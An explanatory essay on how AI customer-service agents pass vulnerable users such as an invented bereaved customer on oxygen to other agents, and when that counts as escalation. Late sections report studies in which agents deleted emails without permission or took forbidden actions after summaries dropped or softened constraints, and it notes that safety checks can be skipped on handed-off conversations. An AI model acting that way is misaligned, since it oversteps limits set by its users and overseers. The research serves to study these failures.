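# Passing vulnerable users between AI agents instead of to people

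## How AI support systems pass users along, and who counts as vulnerable

Companies can now build a customer service department out of several AI agents, each a language model that a developer has given instructions and tools for one role, such as sorting incoming messages or handling bills. When a customer needs something outside that role, the software passes the conversation to another agent. These transfers are routine and usually harmless. For example, a customer who wants money back is sent to the agent that issues refunds. Transfers become a safety question when the customer is ill, in debt, grieving or confused. Companies often promise to escalate these customers' cases, which means moving them to someone or something better able to handle them. The word "escalate" suggests that a person will take over, but the case may go to another AI agent.

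Surveys suggest that AI agents have spread quickly in customer service, although the fullest figures come from a company that sells them. Salesforce's *State of Service* (2026) surveyed 3,075 service professionals in 13 countries in March and April 2026. Sixty-six percent worked for organisations that use agentic AI, which Salesforce describes as autonomous systems that take action, up from 39% a year earlier. Where organisations used AI to resolve cases, it did 40% of that work without a person. Respondents did not know who had commissioned the survey, which makes bias towards Salesforce less likely, but they were still reporting on their own employers' projects. Gartner (2026), a research firm, surveyed 199 service leaders and found that AI spending rose 38% while service budgets as a whole rose 2%. Salesforce does not report how often one AI agent passes a customer to another.

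The British energy supplier Octopus Energy (2026) announced in July that customers in an early trial gave its AI assistant, Arlo, a satisfaction score of 76%, against 72% for comparable human replies. Arlo answers routine questions, and customers can always speak to a person. Another supplier, British Gas, tells customers in *How we use Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that AI writes replies to their queries but makes no final decisions about their accounts.

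### A bill, a bereavement and an oxygen machine

Joan Pryce, an invented customer, is 72 and has lived alone since her husband died seven weeks ago. At night she uses an oxygen concentrator, which runs on mains electricity. Her husband dealt with the energy supplier, and the energy account is still in his name. The bank has frozen the bank account that paid the direct debit, so two payments have failed, and the supplier has sent a letter asking for £412. Late one evening Joan types into the chat window on the supplier's website: "I've had a letter saying we owe £412. My husband always did this and he has passed away. I can't pay it all at once and I need the electric on for my oxygen machine."

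Most companies would probably call Joan a vulnerable customer, but it helps to be exact about why. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates banks, insurers and lenders, has a definition specific enough to use outside finance. In the FCA's *Guidance for firms on the fair treatment of vulnerable customers* (2021), vulnerable customers are people whose personal circumstances leave them especially susceptible to harm, above all when a firm fails to take appropriate care. The FCA names four drivers of that risk:

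- Health: conditions or illnesses that affect a person's ability to carry out everyday tasks.
- Life events: bereavement, job loss, the end of a relationship, new caring duties.
- Resilience: a low ability to withstand financial or emotional shocks, for instance because of debt or low savings.
- Capability: little knowledge of money matters or confidence in handling them, or weak literacy or digital skills.

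Joan has a characteristic of vulnerability under every heading. She depends on a machine, she has just lost her husband, she has no savings to cover the bill, and she has never managed the account. The FCA warns that such characteristics overlap and reinforce one another. For example, a bereavement can lead to mental ill-health, which makes it harder to manage money.

The clause about the firm's own care matters as much as the list. In one of the FCA's examples, a borrower loses a job or falls ill, the lender doesn't ease the mortgage payments, and the borrower turns to more expensive credit. The lender has left the customer more vulnerable than the job loss or illness alone would have. By the same logic, Joan's risk depends partly on how the supplier handles her message.

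Vulnerability also comes and goes. The FCA treats it as a spectrum along which anyone can move, and contrasts a hospital stay with long-term unemployment. Ofgem, the energy regulator for Great Britain, takes a similar view in its *Consumer vulnerability strategy progress report* (2026), describing vulnerability as broader than affordability and saying it can be "dynamic, complex and transient". Last summer, the supplier could have seen the Pryce household as two people, one of them ill, with every bill paid. A label it put on the account then would be badly out of date now.

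The group of users who may be vulnerable is too large for a company to simply route to its staff. Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA Financial Lives 2024 survey* (2025), a law-firm blog's digest of the regulator's findings, reports that 26.4 million UK adults, or 49%, had at least one characteristic of vulnerability in May 2024. The FCA cautions that not everyone with such a characteristic is vulnerable. The figure is therefore an estimate of how many people might need different treatment at some point, and it is little help to a supplier in deciding which conversations are urgent.

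Many of these people will not volunteer the information either. In research behind the FCA's *Vulnerable customers encouraged to open up to firms* (2025), only 42% of customers in vulnerable circumstances had told a financial firm about them. Reasons for keeping quiet included embarrassment (37%), not wanting different treatment (24%), fear of a worse deal (23%) and not knowing that the firm would help (19%). Of those who did tell a firm, 74% thought that staff had asked the right questions. That figure may make firms look slightly better than they are, since people probably open up more readily to considerate ones. The research covers banks and insurers, and energy customers might behave differently.

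But suppose Joan is more reserved and types only "Can I pay this in instalments?" Suppliers run a Priority Services Register, which Ofgem's *Join your supplier’s Priority Services Register* describes as free extra help with gas and electricity supply, but customers have to contact their supplier to join. If Joan never has, the supplier's AI agents will find no entry for her, and a design that reacts only to a plea for help or to certain words will treat her as an ordinary late payer. AI might also help her. Ofgem's *Understanding AI in the energy sector* notes that AI can help companies identify customers who need extra support, and software can detect a pattern such as two failed payments after years of regular ones. Someone has to build that check and decide where to send the conversation when it detects such a pattern.

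### From triage agent to specialist

In the case where Joan mentions her oxygen machine, her message goes first to a triage agent, which works out what a customer wants and passes the conversation to a specialist. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* describes an agent as a model, a set of tools and a set of instructions. The tools are functions, such as "look up account", that the developer lists for the model. A language model only produces text, so when it outputs the name of a function, the surrounding software runs it.

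A transfer is one of these functions. OpenAI's *Handoffs* describes how transfers work in the Agents SDK, the company's software kit for developers. The developer lists the agents to which the triage agent may pass a conversation, and the kit turns each into a tool with a name such as `transfer_to_refund_agent`. Joan's supplier might have one called `transfer_to_billing_agent`. The model receives the triage instructions, Joan's message and a short description of each tool, and it outputs the name of one. If it outputs the billing tool's name, the software makes the billing agent active, and the model writes the next reply to Joan using that agent's instructions and tools.

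The agent that takes over, called the receiving agent, can run on the same model as the first. In OpenAI's sample code, the billing agent and the refund agent differ only in name, and in a working system they may be one model with two sets of instructions. Joan then gains from the transfer only what the developer wrote into the second set.

The choice of tool therefore matters a great deal. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* advises developers to give each specialist a narrow job and a short description, and to add a new agent only where the work needs different instructions, tools or policy. This is sensible advice for ordinary requests, but Joan's message contains a debt, a death and a medical dependency, and the model has to pick one destination. It could reasonably pick a billing agent. The same guide describes another arrangement, in which the main agent consults specialists as tools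 and stays responsible for the final answer. Joan would then deal with the same agent throughout, and that agent would consult the billing specialist.

Developers can also control transfers themselves instead of leaving the decision to the model. Google Cloud's *Handoff rules* let them force a transfer once a condition is met, or block it until then. Google's example sends authenticated users to one agent and unauthenticated users to another. A rule could send every customer who mentions medical equipment to a specialist team. But a rule that requires authentication could block Joan's transfer, because the account is in her late husband's name and she may not pass the identity check.

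The handoff record, which is what the receiving agent sees, depends on settings. By default, OpenAI's kit passes on the entire conversation, so the billing agent would see Joan's sentence about the oxygen machine. The developer can add a filter to shorten the history, and one ready-made filter removes the traces of earlier tool use. If the triage agent had looked up the account and found an old note about medical equipment, this filter would remove the note but keep Joan's own words. Vapi, a platform for voice agents, has coarser settings that give the next assistant all messages, only the most recent few, or none. The harm from such cuts depends on what is lost when one agent briefs another, but they are ordinary options, and Vapi recommends them for relevance, privacy and shorter prompts.

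Software updates can also change the defaults for a deployer, the organisation that offers the system to users. According to OpenAI's *Release process/changelog*, version 0.6.0 of the kit's Python edition began to pack the earlier conversation into a single recap message instead of passing on the separate turns. Version 0.7.0 made this optional and off by default. For a deployer that installed both updates without changing its settings, the first changed what its receiving agents received and the second reversed that change.

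The triage agent can also attach a label to the transfer, giving a reason and a priority. OpenAI's example is a duplicate charge with priority "high". The label goes to the developer's own code, which can log it or act on it. It does not itself change where the transfer goes or replace the history that the receiving agent works from. The triage agent could label Joan's case "oxygen machine, urgent", but unless the developer has written code that acts on the label, her case goes to the same billing agent in the same way.

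Handing a conversation from one agent to another can bypass safety checks. Developers can attach guardrails, which automatically check an agent's input and output. A newer edition of *Handoffs* for Python explains that within a single run, input checks apply only to the first agent in the chain, and output checks only to the agent that produces the final answer. If a supplier puts a distress check on its billing agent's input, the check will not run on a message that came in through triage.

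Joan may not notice any of this. OpenAI recommends that developers put a standard passage about transfers at the start of each agent's instructions, because models then use the transfer tools more reliably. The passage includes an instruction not to mention the transfers to the user. This spares a customer who wants a refund some unnecessary detail, but it also means Joan cannot tell whether anything has happened since she wrote about her oxygen machine.

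### The human queue as one more destination

In this design, human handover is one more tool that the developer has to add, on the same list as the billing agent. Twilio (2026), which sells communications software, shows developers how to create a ready-made handoff tool, register it with the model, and describe in the agent's instructions when to use it. When the model calls the tool, it supplies a reason, the software puts the customer in a queue, and the member of staff who picks up the conversation can see an AI-written summary of it. If the developer never registers the tool, the model cannot transfer Joan to a person, whatever she writes.

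A destination may also be available only some of the time. OpenAI's kit has a setting that switches each transfer on or off while the system runs, so a supplier could offer the human queue during office hours and hide it at eleven at night, when Joan is writing. Nor does a destination's name guarantee that it leads to a person. OpenAI's sample code includes an "Escalation agent", which is an AI agent like the rest. Whether a transfer to it would count as an escalation depends on how that term is defined, and the software doesn't define it.

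Some deployers want no human option at all. Zendesk, which makes customer service software, publishes instructions for customers who say, "I don't want end users to contact a human." In one version of the product, the administrator unticks "Add option to talk to a human" in the settings for the start of the conversation, for replies the user marks as helpful, for replies marked unhelpful, and for cases where the AI agent has no answer. In another version, the administrator deletes the escalation step from the conversation flow. Zendesk then tells the administrator to write a message explaining that no handoff will happen and that the AI agent cannot create a ticket, and directing users to a phone number, form or email address.

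There are innocent reasons to do this. A shop may want a chat window that only answers questions about opening hours, and a plain notice with a phone number is better for people than a button that doesn't connect them to anyone. But if Joan calls the number at that hour, the office may be closed. In the Salesforce survey, 77% of companies with customer-facing AI said that customers could ask for a human representative at any point, and the other 23% did not say so. In a separate survey of 3,566 customers, Gartner (2026) found that 87% consider the option of reaching a human agent essential when a company uses generative AI for service.

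### What a handover between people passes on

Hospitals have had to think carefully about transfers because patients get new clinicians at every shift change. According to *Tool: Handoff*, training material from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), a clinician handing over a patient must pass on information about the patient, responsibility for them, and the authority to make decisions.

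Information includes the facts of the case, but also how certain the diagnosis is, how the patient has responded to treatment, what has changed recently, and what to do if things go wrong. In AHRQ's worked example, a junior doctor hands an unstable patient to the night team. The doctor explains that the patient needs breathing treatment every two hours and a blood test after each one, goes through what the nurses should do if the results are poor, and then lets the colleague taking over repeat the plan back and ask questions.

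Responsibility is the duty to see that those things get done. Under AHRQ's rule, the first clinician keeps this duty until the second has understood and accepted it. Sending a note is not enough, because the sender cannot assume that anyone has read it. AHRQ considers acknowledgement especially important when the handoff is electronic. Authority is the power to act, for example to change the treatment. Investigations of serious medical errors have repeatedly found confusion about who was responsible or when authority passed.

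The same things can go right or wrong in an ordinary service department. In one of the FCA's case studies, a seriously ill man told a provider of equity release (a way to raise money against a house) about his condition. The provider moved him to a specialist team, which explained his options without pressing him, and he decided against the product. In another, a man with a mental health condition tried to manage his sick partner's bank account. He rang several times, had to explain the situation again each time, and never found a person or team responsible for resolving it.

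The transfer tool in OpenAI's kit covers the first item well on its default setting, because it passes on the whole conversation. The receiving agent's authority depends on which tools the developer gave it. The supplier's billing agent might be able to set up a payment plan for Joan but not stop a disconnection. The kit has no equivalent of the night doctor's acknowledgement of responsibility. The transfer takes effect when the triage agent calls the tool, and the billing agent has no step at which to accept or refuse the case.

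## What makes a transfer an escalation

When the triage agent passes Joan to the billing agent, her supplier might log the transfer as an escalation, but people who design AI agents disagree about whether it is one. In *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, Safin and Balta (2026) use the word only when an agent stops and brings in a person. They call passing work to another agent delegation and treat it as a step in the opposite direction because the system then runs with less human involvement. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, Tallam (2026) defines escalation as sending a decision to a "higher-authority adjudicator", which may be a human or an agent with more authority. In *LEASH* (2026), a method for AI agents that operate computers, a weak agent escalates to a stronger one without involving a person.

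These definitions also differ on what is transferred. In *LEASH*, the strong agent takes over the whole task and keeps it to the end. In Tallam's design, the first agent waits for a ruling and then carries on, so only the decision is transferred. That difference could matter a lot to Joan, because if the billing agent asks a manager to approve a twelve-month payment plan, the manager can say yes without learning about the oxygen machine.

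It therefore makes sense to define escalation for vulnerable users by the whole case. An agent escalates when it reaches the limit of what it can or should do and passes the case to a recipient that can go beyond that limit and takes the case on. Companies also route, refer and review difficult cases, and any of these is easy to mistake for escalation.

| | What happens to Joan | Who has her case afterwards |
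|---|---|---|
| Routing | The triage agent sends her to billing because she mentioned a bill | The billing agent |
| Referral | The agent gives her the number of a debt charity | Joan, who has to ring and explain everything again |
| Review | A second agent or a member of staff checks the reply to her | The first agent |
| Escalation | The billing agent cannot stop a disconnection, so it passes her to a recipient that can | The new recipient |

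Routing and escalation can use the same transfer tool. A transfer to billing would be an escalation if the billing agent had a power that Joan needed and the triage agent lacked. Referral is sometimes best. If Joan were struggling to breathe, she should ring 999, and an agent that kept her chatting while it looked for the right queue would endanger her. But a referral leaves Joan to make the call herself, and nothing more happens if she doesn't.

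Review can come before or after the user gets a reply. Safin and Balta describe a checkpoint, a fixed pause at which a person approves, rejects or corrects an agent's output. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes later review by a tiny group who had to search through millions of ChatGPT messages and could not keep up. Reading a conversation afterwards may help protect the next user, but the person who wrote those messages talked only to the model.

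### Five things a transfer can change

A transfer can change how competent the recipient is, what it is authorized to do, how independent it is of the first agent's errors, how accountable it is for the outcome, and what the user knows about who they are dealing with. A transfer doesn't have to change all five to be an escalation.

In *LEASH*, competence is the only test for escalation. The system scores the weak agent's uncertainty when a task arrives and again at each action. The first time a score crosses its threshold, the strong agent receives the instruction, the current screenshot and the most recent steps. The designers set the thresholds by quota. If they want 30% of tasks to reach the strong agent, and 10% go there at the start, the later check must send (0.30 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10), or about 22%, of the rest. This is a reasonable way to ration an expensive model, but it would be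 a poor way to find a vulnerable user like Joan, because a billing agent can be quite sure how to set up a payment plan and still miss the sentence about the oxygen machine.

Escalation requires a recipient competent enough to handle the problem, but the recipient needs to be more competent than the first agent only if that agent lacked the skill. A duty manager who can stop a disconnection is a good recipient even if they know less about tariffs than the billing agent. When a good answer can solve the problem, a tired manager is a step down from a stronger model that would handle it better. But Joan also needs someone to give an instruction about her supply, which even a well-written reply to her can't do.

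How much competence is enough depends on the cost of a mistake. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) gives a rule that an agent should defer to a human when the expected cost of an error is greater than the cost of the human's labour. If staff time costs £5 per case and a mistake about a refund costs £20, the agent should escalate when it has more than a 25% chance of being wrong. If a mistake about Joan's electricity costs £5,000, the threshold falls to 0.1%. The rule counts only labour as a cost of escalating, so in effect it assumes that the human gets the answer right. That assumption has to be dropped when the recipient is an AI. If the first agent is wrong with probability *p* and the recipient with probability *q*, the transfer saves (*p* − *q*) times the cost of a mistake. *q* has to be the recipient's error rate on the difficult cases that reach it, which may be much higher than its average.

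Escalation also requires a recipient with the authority to take the step the case needs. *Think Before You Act* (2026), a proposal for governing autonomous agents, has an agent stop and hand the decision to human oversight when a rule forbids the action, when the action can't be undone, or when the agent is unsure whether it is permissible. The reasoning is that people refer decisions upwards when they reach the limit of their own authority.

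An agent can't give its successor powers that it doesn't have. Tallam builds this into the design as a security rule. If *K*ᵢ is the set of things one agent in a chain may do, the next agent's set must lie inside it:

*K*ᵢ₊₁ ⊆ *K*ᵢ

The last agent in a chain of transfers can do only what every earlier agent was also permitted to do. This rule is meant to stop a hijacked agent from gaining powers by passing work along. But it also means that a triage agent that can only look up accounts and write notes can pass on at most those two powers. If a deployer applies the rule to every transfer and builds no separate route upwards, its agents cannot find Joan a recipient with more authority. The deployer has to grant that authority directly.

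For a transfer to be an escalation, the recipient needs enough competence and authority for the case, and more of whichever the first agent lacked. Many distressed people don't need anyone to waive or authorise anything. Someone who is frightened at two in the morning may mainly need a better listener, so a transfer to a more skilled recipient with no extra powers could be an escalation. The competence and authority needed can also change during the conversation. If the frightened person mentions having taken tablets, the recipient has to be able to send help or reach someone who can.

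Independence matters because two agents can make the same mistake. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, a handbook for developers, Roitman (2026) calculates that if one agent fails at a task 20% of the time, three agents attempting it will all fail only 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). That holds only if their failures are independent. If the three run on the same model and misread the same sentence, they could all fail as often as 20% of the time.

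Whether a case needs an independent recipient depends on the reason for the transfer. If the triage agent understands Joan but lacks permission to protect her supply, it does no harm if the recipient reasons the same way. If Joan disputes the debt, or the agent isn't sure what she means, a recipient that repeats the same reasoning won't help her. An agent's worst mistakes are the ones it hasn't noticed, so nobody can tell at the moment of transfer which kind of case this is, which is a good reason to require some independence every time. The recipient should be able to read the user's own words, ask the user questions and reach a different conclusion. Requiring more would rule out most handovers between people, since even the night doctor in AHRQ's example starts from what the day doctor says.

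A transfer can satisfy everything above and still fail Joan if the recipient isn't answerable for her case. The recipient might have the power to stop her disconnection but also have 400 other cases in its queue, and there might be nobody who would notice if hers expired. She needs a case owner, the one party that must act until another has accepted the case. *Governed AI-Agent Coordination for Dementia Care* (2026), a design for agents that help people at home, proposes showing professionals who currently has authority and which obligations are still open, instead of a general risk score.

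An AI agent can meet this requirement and own Joan's case in the practical sense if a named person or team answers for what it does. Software is good at keeping a task open and raising an alarm when a deadline passes, but a language model can't lose its job or pay damages, so a person or an organisation has to answer for the result. The deployer has to name that person or team beforehand because, as Safin and Balta warn, mistakes by a sub-agent are harder to attribute than mistakes in a direct human decision.

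Escalation requires everything on the list except the user's knowledge. Moving an unconscious patient to intensive care is still an escalation, even though the patient doesn't know about it. But Joan is awake and deciding what to do next. If she thinks a person has taken over, she may stop trying to reach one, or not ask her neighbour about a spare cylinder. A supplier that protected her supply without telling her would have escalated her case but treated her badly. This is a strong reason to tell users about every transfer, whether or not it is an escalation. The dementia-care design has a sensible list of what to tell them: what the system observed, what will happen next, who will receive the information, and how to correct or stop the action.

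A transfer is an escalation when it meets four conditions. The recipient takes on the whole case and can reach its own conclusion. It has enough competence and authority to deal with the case, and more than the first agent had of whichever the first agent lacked. A named person or team is accountable for what the recipient does.

### ChatGPT's safety router

The best-known transfer of distressed users from one model to another took place inside ChatGPT. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2 September 2025), OpenAI said it would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of "acute distress", to a reasoning model like GPT-5-thinking, whichever model the user had chosen. Reasoning models spend longer working through a problem before they answer, and OpenAI said its tests showed that they followed safety guidelines more consistently and were harder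 to manipulate.

Users noticed the switching later that month. On 28 September, *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, by a user called lex-au (2025), traced prompts meant for GPT-5 to an undocumented model called gpt-5-chat-safety. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, responded with a statement, which the software developer Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog. Turley wrote that the system might switch models when conversations touched on "sensitive and emotional topics", which covers far more than acute distress. He said that it worked message by message, that each switch was temporary, and that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked.

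Otherwise, as The Decoder reported, users got no notice of the switch, though one user on OpenAI's own forum complained, in *GPT‑5 Used Despite Selecting GPT‑4o*, of replies labelled "GPT-5 used". TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* found that users had no way to turn the switching off, and quoted one who complained of "silent overrides". Telling people is clearly feasible. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, when a safety check flags a message to Claude Fable 5 or 5.1, the user sees a notice, the reply carries the name of the model that wrote it, and a setting turns automatic switching off. Those checks look for things like help with cyberattacks, though, and a person in despair might find such a notice cold or alarming. The switch is also to a less capable model and is meant to limit what a user can obtain, so it isn't an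 escalation.

OpenAI soon changed which model received these transfers. Its *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (October 2025) says that sensitive messages to GPT-5 Auto or a non-reasoning model would now go to GPT-5 Instant, which replies faster. OpenAI's reason, quoted in Digitpatrox's *OpenAI confirms GPT-5 is now better at handling mental and emotional distress*, was that GPT-5 Instant now did "just as well" as the thinking model on these questions. OpenAI had updated ChatGPT's default model on 3 October to recognise distress better, according to its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025). Someone already using GPT-5 Instant would therefore stay with the same model. That could well be an improvement, since it is better for the first agent to handle the conversation well than to transfer the user to another that can.

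OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) is the most recent detailed account. It describes training ChatGPT to notice danger that builds up over a conversation, and introduces "safety summaries", short notes that a specialised model writes about earlier warning signs. ChatGPT keeps these notes for a limited time and uses them in later conversations only when there is a serious safety concern. In effect, they are a handoff record from one chat to the next. OpenAI doesn't mention the router, and it is unclear whether ChatGPT still switches models between messages.

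By the definition above, the September router offered more competence, if OpenAI's tests were right, and some independence, since a different model read the message. OpenAI did not announce any new powers for the receiving model. No one took on the case, because the next message could go back to the previous model. The September announcement's statement that OpenAI "remains accountable for the choices we make" was about its product decisions, and it was equally true before and after each switch. The switch was therefore routing rather than escalation, and OpenAI also calls it routing. It may still have done a lot of good, because a better model for one message could help someone who needs one careful reply at a bad moment more than a slow queue for a person would.

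On the same day, OpenAI announced a feature that does bring in a person, by alerting parents when the system detects that their teenager is in acute distress. An alert doesn't transfer the conversation, but it can reach someone who can go to the teenager in person. In October 2026, testers for the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, and received no alerts. OpenAI said the testing did not reflect how its safeguards for teenagers work, according to Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026).

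### The chain from agent to caregiver agent to human

Roitman's handbook uses one example throughout, the Guardian Angel System, in which five AI agents look after a person with diabetes. One of them, the safety critic, checks advice about blood glucose. If its confidence in a recommendation falls below 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, it sends a caregiver agent the recommendation, the safety concern, its confidence score and a more cautious alternative. The caregiver agent then chooses the original advice or the alternative, or passes the case to a human clinician. Roitman calls this three-level chain "the production pattern for high-stakes agentic systems".

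That is a big claim to make without naming any service that works this way or giving results from one. The preface describes the system as purely illustrative, and its glucose readings come from a simulator. The phrase is best read as one experienced engineer's recommendation.

The caregiver agent, at the middle level, is the weak part of the chain. It has authority, including the authority to release advice that the safety critic has just held back, but the description gives no reason to think it judges glucose advice better than the critic does. The companion code takes every agent's model from one shared setting, so unless a developer changes this, the caregiver agent will tend to make the same mistakes as the critic. No named person is accountable for its choice. The step from critic to caregiver agent is a decision about whether to escalate, and escalation happens only if the case goes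 on to the clinician.

Elsewhere, in a table of the five agents, the handbook lists the same agent as only a notifier, which writes and sends alerts to family, nurses or emergency services once another agent has decided that people are needed. The difference matters to the patient because an agent with discretion can end the case before it reaches a person.

One reasonable defence of the middle level is that something has to filter alerts, because clinicians who receive hundreds a night will start to miss the ones that matter. The question is how strict the filter should be. Roitman advises elsewhere that a medical agent escalate whenever its estimated chance of success is below 0.9, a stricter threshold than the 0.7 in the example, although the two numbers don't measure quite the same thing. A better design would let the caregiver agent put the cautious alternative into effect at once, but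 let only a clinician release the advice that the critic had doubted. The patient would be protected within seconds, and the caregiver agent's mistakes would usually be on the side of caution.

### A supervisor with nothing extra

Suppose Joan gets frustrated and types "I want to speak to your manager." She sees a notice that a supervisor has joined the chat. The supervisor is the same model as the billing agent and has the same tools, but it has been prompted to act senior and reassuring.

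This transfer isn't an escalation. Like the billing agent, the supervisor can't stop a disconnection, and it will probably misunderstand whatever the billing agent misunderstood. In the earlier sum, *q* is close to *p*, so the transfer saves almost nothing.

Transferring Joan to another AI agent might still help. In a long conversation, a model can get stuck repeating a failed approach, and Roitman recommends starting a new agent with a clean history when that happens. A supervisor agent with fresh instructions might notice the oxygen machine that the billing agent had stopped considering. That justifies building a second attempt into the system, but not calling it a supervisor, because Joan will take the title to mean that she has reached the top and may give up if it says no.

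The same agent could become a proper recipient without changing how it talks to users. The supplier would have to give it a tool to put disconnections on hold and let it read the original conversation. The supplier would also have to let it disagree with the billing agent, preferably run it on a different model, and name a duty manager responsible for its open cases.

### A person who may only read out the answer

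Suppose the transfer does reach a person, Priya. Her screen shows Joan's messages next to a reply that an AI agent has drafted. Her employer lets her correct the spelling and press send, but she can't write her own reply, change the account or ring the network operator.

Transferring a case to a person is not necessarily an escalation. Priya may understand Joan's situation far better than any of the AI agents, perhaps because she has cared for a parent on oxygen. But she has no authority to act on her own conclusions, so she can only pass on the AI agent's decision to Joan. If the supplier names Priya as the case owner, it makes her take the blame for something she can't influence.

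Priya does make some difference. If Joan stopped replying halfway through a sentence about her breathing, Priya might ignore the rules and ring an ambulance. Joan may also find some comfort in talking to a person at that hour. But a company can't keep users safe by relying on staff to break its rules.

Formal powers aren't enough to make a transfer an escalation either. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) treats human involvement as a control that can itself fail when people get used to alerts, misunderstand the risk, or rubber-stamp a recommendation because the agent stated it confidently. If Priya had every power she lacks but only ninety seconds per case, she might still send the drafts. A deployer can check for this by looking at how often its staff depart from the AI agent's suggestions, and what happens to those staff when they do.

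### Whether the recipient has to be a person

Safin and Balta, *Act or Escalate?* and *Think Before You Act* all describe escalation as a move to a human. This is a sensible rule of thumb, because a person usually meets several of the conditions at once. A manager doesn't share the model's blind spots, often has powers that the company hasn't given to software, and can answer for the result. But a person can also fail to meet the conditions, as in Priya's case.

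A case can also be escalated without being passed to a person. Suppose the billing agent passes Joan to a duty agent at eleven at night, when the supplier's office is closed. The duty agent runs on a different model and reads the whole conversation. The supplier has authorised it to block any disconnection for 14 days, send out a backup oxygen supply and wake the on-call manager, who is responsible for every case the agent holds. It asks Joan how long her cylinders would last, blocks the disconnection, tells her that it is an AI agent, and books a call from the bereavement team at nine. It would be odd to say that her case had not been escalated, especially if sending her to Priya would have counted as an escalation.

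A serious objection to the duty agent is that it can do only what someone thought of in advance, because each of its powers is a tool that a developer wrote. A good manager can do things that nobody wrote down, such as driving round with a generator or ringing a competitor for help. Vulnerable people are especially likely to need this, because illness, debt and grief combine in ways that no list of tools anticipates. Many call-centre staff also have no more freedom than their software gives them. A supplier could give an AI agent a budget and wide discretion, but someone would still have set the limits of that discretion, and sooner or later a case will fall outside them.

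A human doesn't have to receive every escalation, but the route must end with a person who can make exceptions, and every AI agent along it must be able to reach that person while there is still time to help. Some users need a person sooner. They may need a visit, or want to talk to another human being about a death, and no AI agent can meet those needs. The law may also entitle a user to a person, even if the AI agent is doing well.

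## What is lost when one agent briefs another

A duty agent that can block a disconnection will protect Joan only if the handoff record mentions her oxygen machine. If the triage agent sends a summary instead of the conversation, the summary may leave the machine out. It might read, "Customer wants to spread a £412 bill," and nobody further along would know about the machine.

A summary can also mention the machine without affecting what later agents do. Suppose the triage agent writes, "Customer mentions an oxygen machine and would prefer to stay connected." This includes every fact but loses a binding condition, a finding that must restrict what later agents do until someone resolves it. The binding condition in Joan's message was that nobody may disconnect her supply, but the summary turns it into a preference that a billing agent can note and set aside. A manager who checked summaries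 for missing facts would probably approve this one.

### When the fact disappears

Much of the evidence on missing facts comes from compaction, in which a language model in effect hands its work over to itself. A model can take in only so much text at once, so when a long session nears the limit, the software has the model summarise it and carry on from the summary.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, asked an AI agent to suggest emails to delete from an inbox, and told it not to act until the user said so. In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before the session was compacted into a summary. Afterwards it deleted emails without permission in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had left out the instruction. The researchers then planted similar instructions in other long sessions, and the summarising methods they tested kept only 17% of them on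 average. Much more was kept from shorter sessions. In one setting, the better methods kept about 90% when the session was a tenth as long. Joan's chat is short, so a summary is more likely to keep what she said than the 17% average suggests.

Summaries lose some kinds of information more often than others. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) examined 44 real sessions between programmers and coding agents, in which the users had given 269 requirements. The next summary dropped 6.2% of the requirements about what to build but 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. The paper suggests that a model summarises what it needs in order to continue, and it can continue a task without knowing the limits on it. In Joan's case, a summary is therefore more likely to keep "offer a payment plan", which is a next step, than "do not disconnect", which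 is a limit.

The losses also build up. In a software task with three rules against cheating, Salle and colleagues found that the first summary left out about one rule on average, and the tenth about two. Later summaries drew on earlier ones, so they could not restore a rule that had been dropped.

Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, separated the harm of summarising once from the harm of summarising summaries. A chain of eight agents played a small game with hidden rules, one life each, and every agent left the next a note of at most 300 characters. With all six models tested, the chain learned less than a single agent that played eight lives and remembered them all. Liu then let each agent write its note from the full record of earlier lives instead of from the previous note. Although the notes did not get longer, the change recovered 70% to 82% of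 the shortfall in the games where it was largest. If Joan goes from triage to billing to a debt team, the supplier should therefore write the debt team's briefing from her own messages, not from billing's summary of triage's summary.

### When the fact stays but stops nothing

In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied what happens to a binding condition after one agent has correctly identified it. They wrote office tasks in which a rule forbade an action, such as exporting customer data, until a named authority approved it. In one task, a company wants to send a vendor a redacted summary before a deadline but doesn't yet have approval from the security review.

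A reviewer model with the full policy identified the blocker, the unmet condition that ruled out the action. A model then wrote a handoff record, and an executor model chose an action using the record and the task's goal, without the full policy. In the vendor example, the model that wrote the record described the approval as "a formality". The executor acknowledged that approval was missing and tried to send the summary anyway.

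The main experiment had 1,296 runs across six model configurations. The reviewer had identified the blocker correctly in every run, and the permissions never changed, so any failure came from the record or from how the executor used it.

Sun and colleagues describe a blocker with four fields:

- Stop status: whether the action is blocked.
- Prerequisite: what has to happen before anyone may take it.
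- Responsible authority: who can settle the matter.
- Fallback: what the next agent may do in the meantime.

A record's completeness is 1 if all four fields are present and 0 if any is missing. The researchers also judged whether the record still made the action conditional on resolving the blocker. They counted a blocker as deactivated if the record left it out, cut essential parts of it, or kept it only as a caveat or a check for later. The figures below therefore cover both missing facts and facts that the record keeps but no longer treats as conditions for acting.

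| How the record treated the blocker | Blocker deactivated | Forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| Direct copy | 0% | 0% |
| Ownership deferral: leaves the approval to whoever comes next | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Multihop compression: summarises it several times over | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Repeated assurances that the risk is low | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Plan assimilation: treats it as a change to an existing plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |
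| Precedent: points to a similar case in the past | 38.3% | 24.2% |
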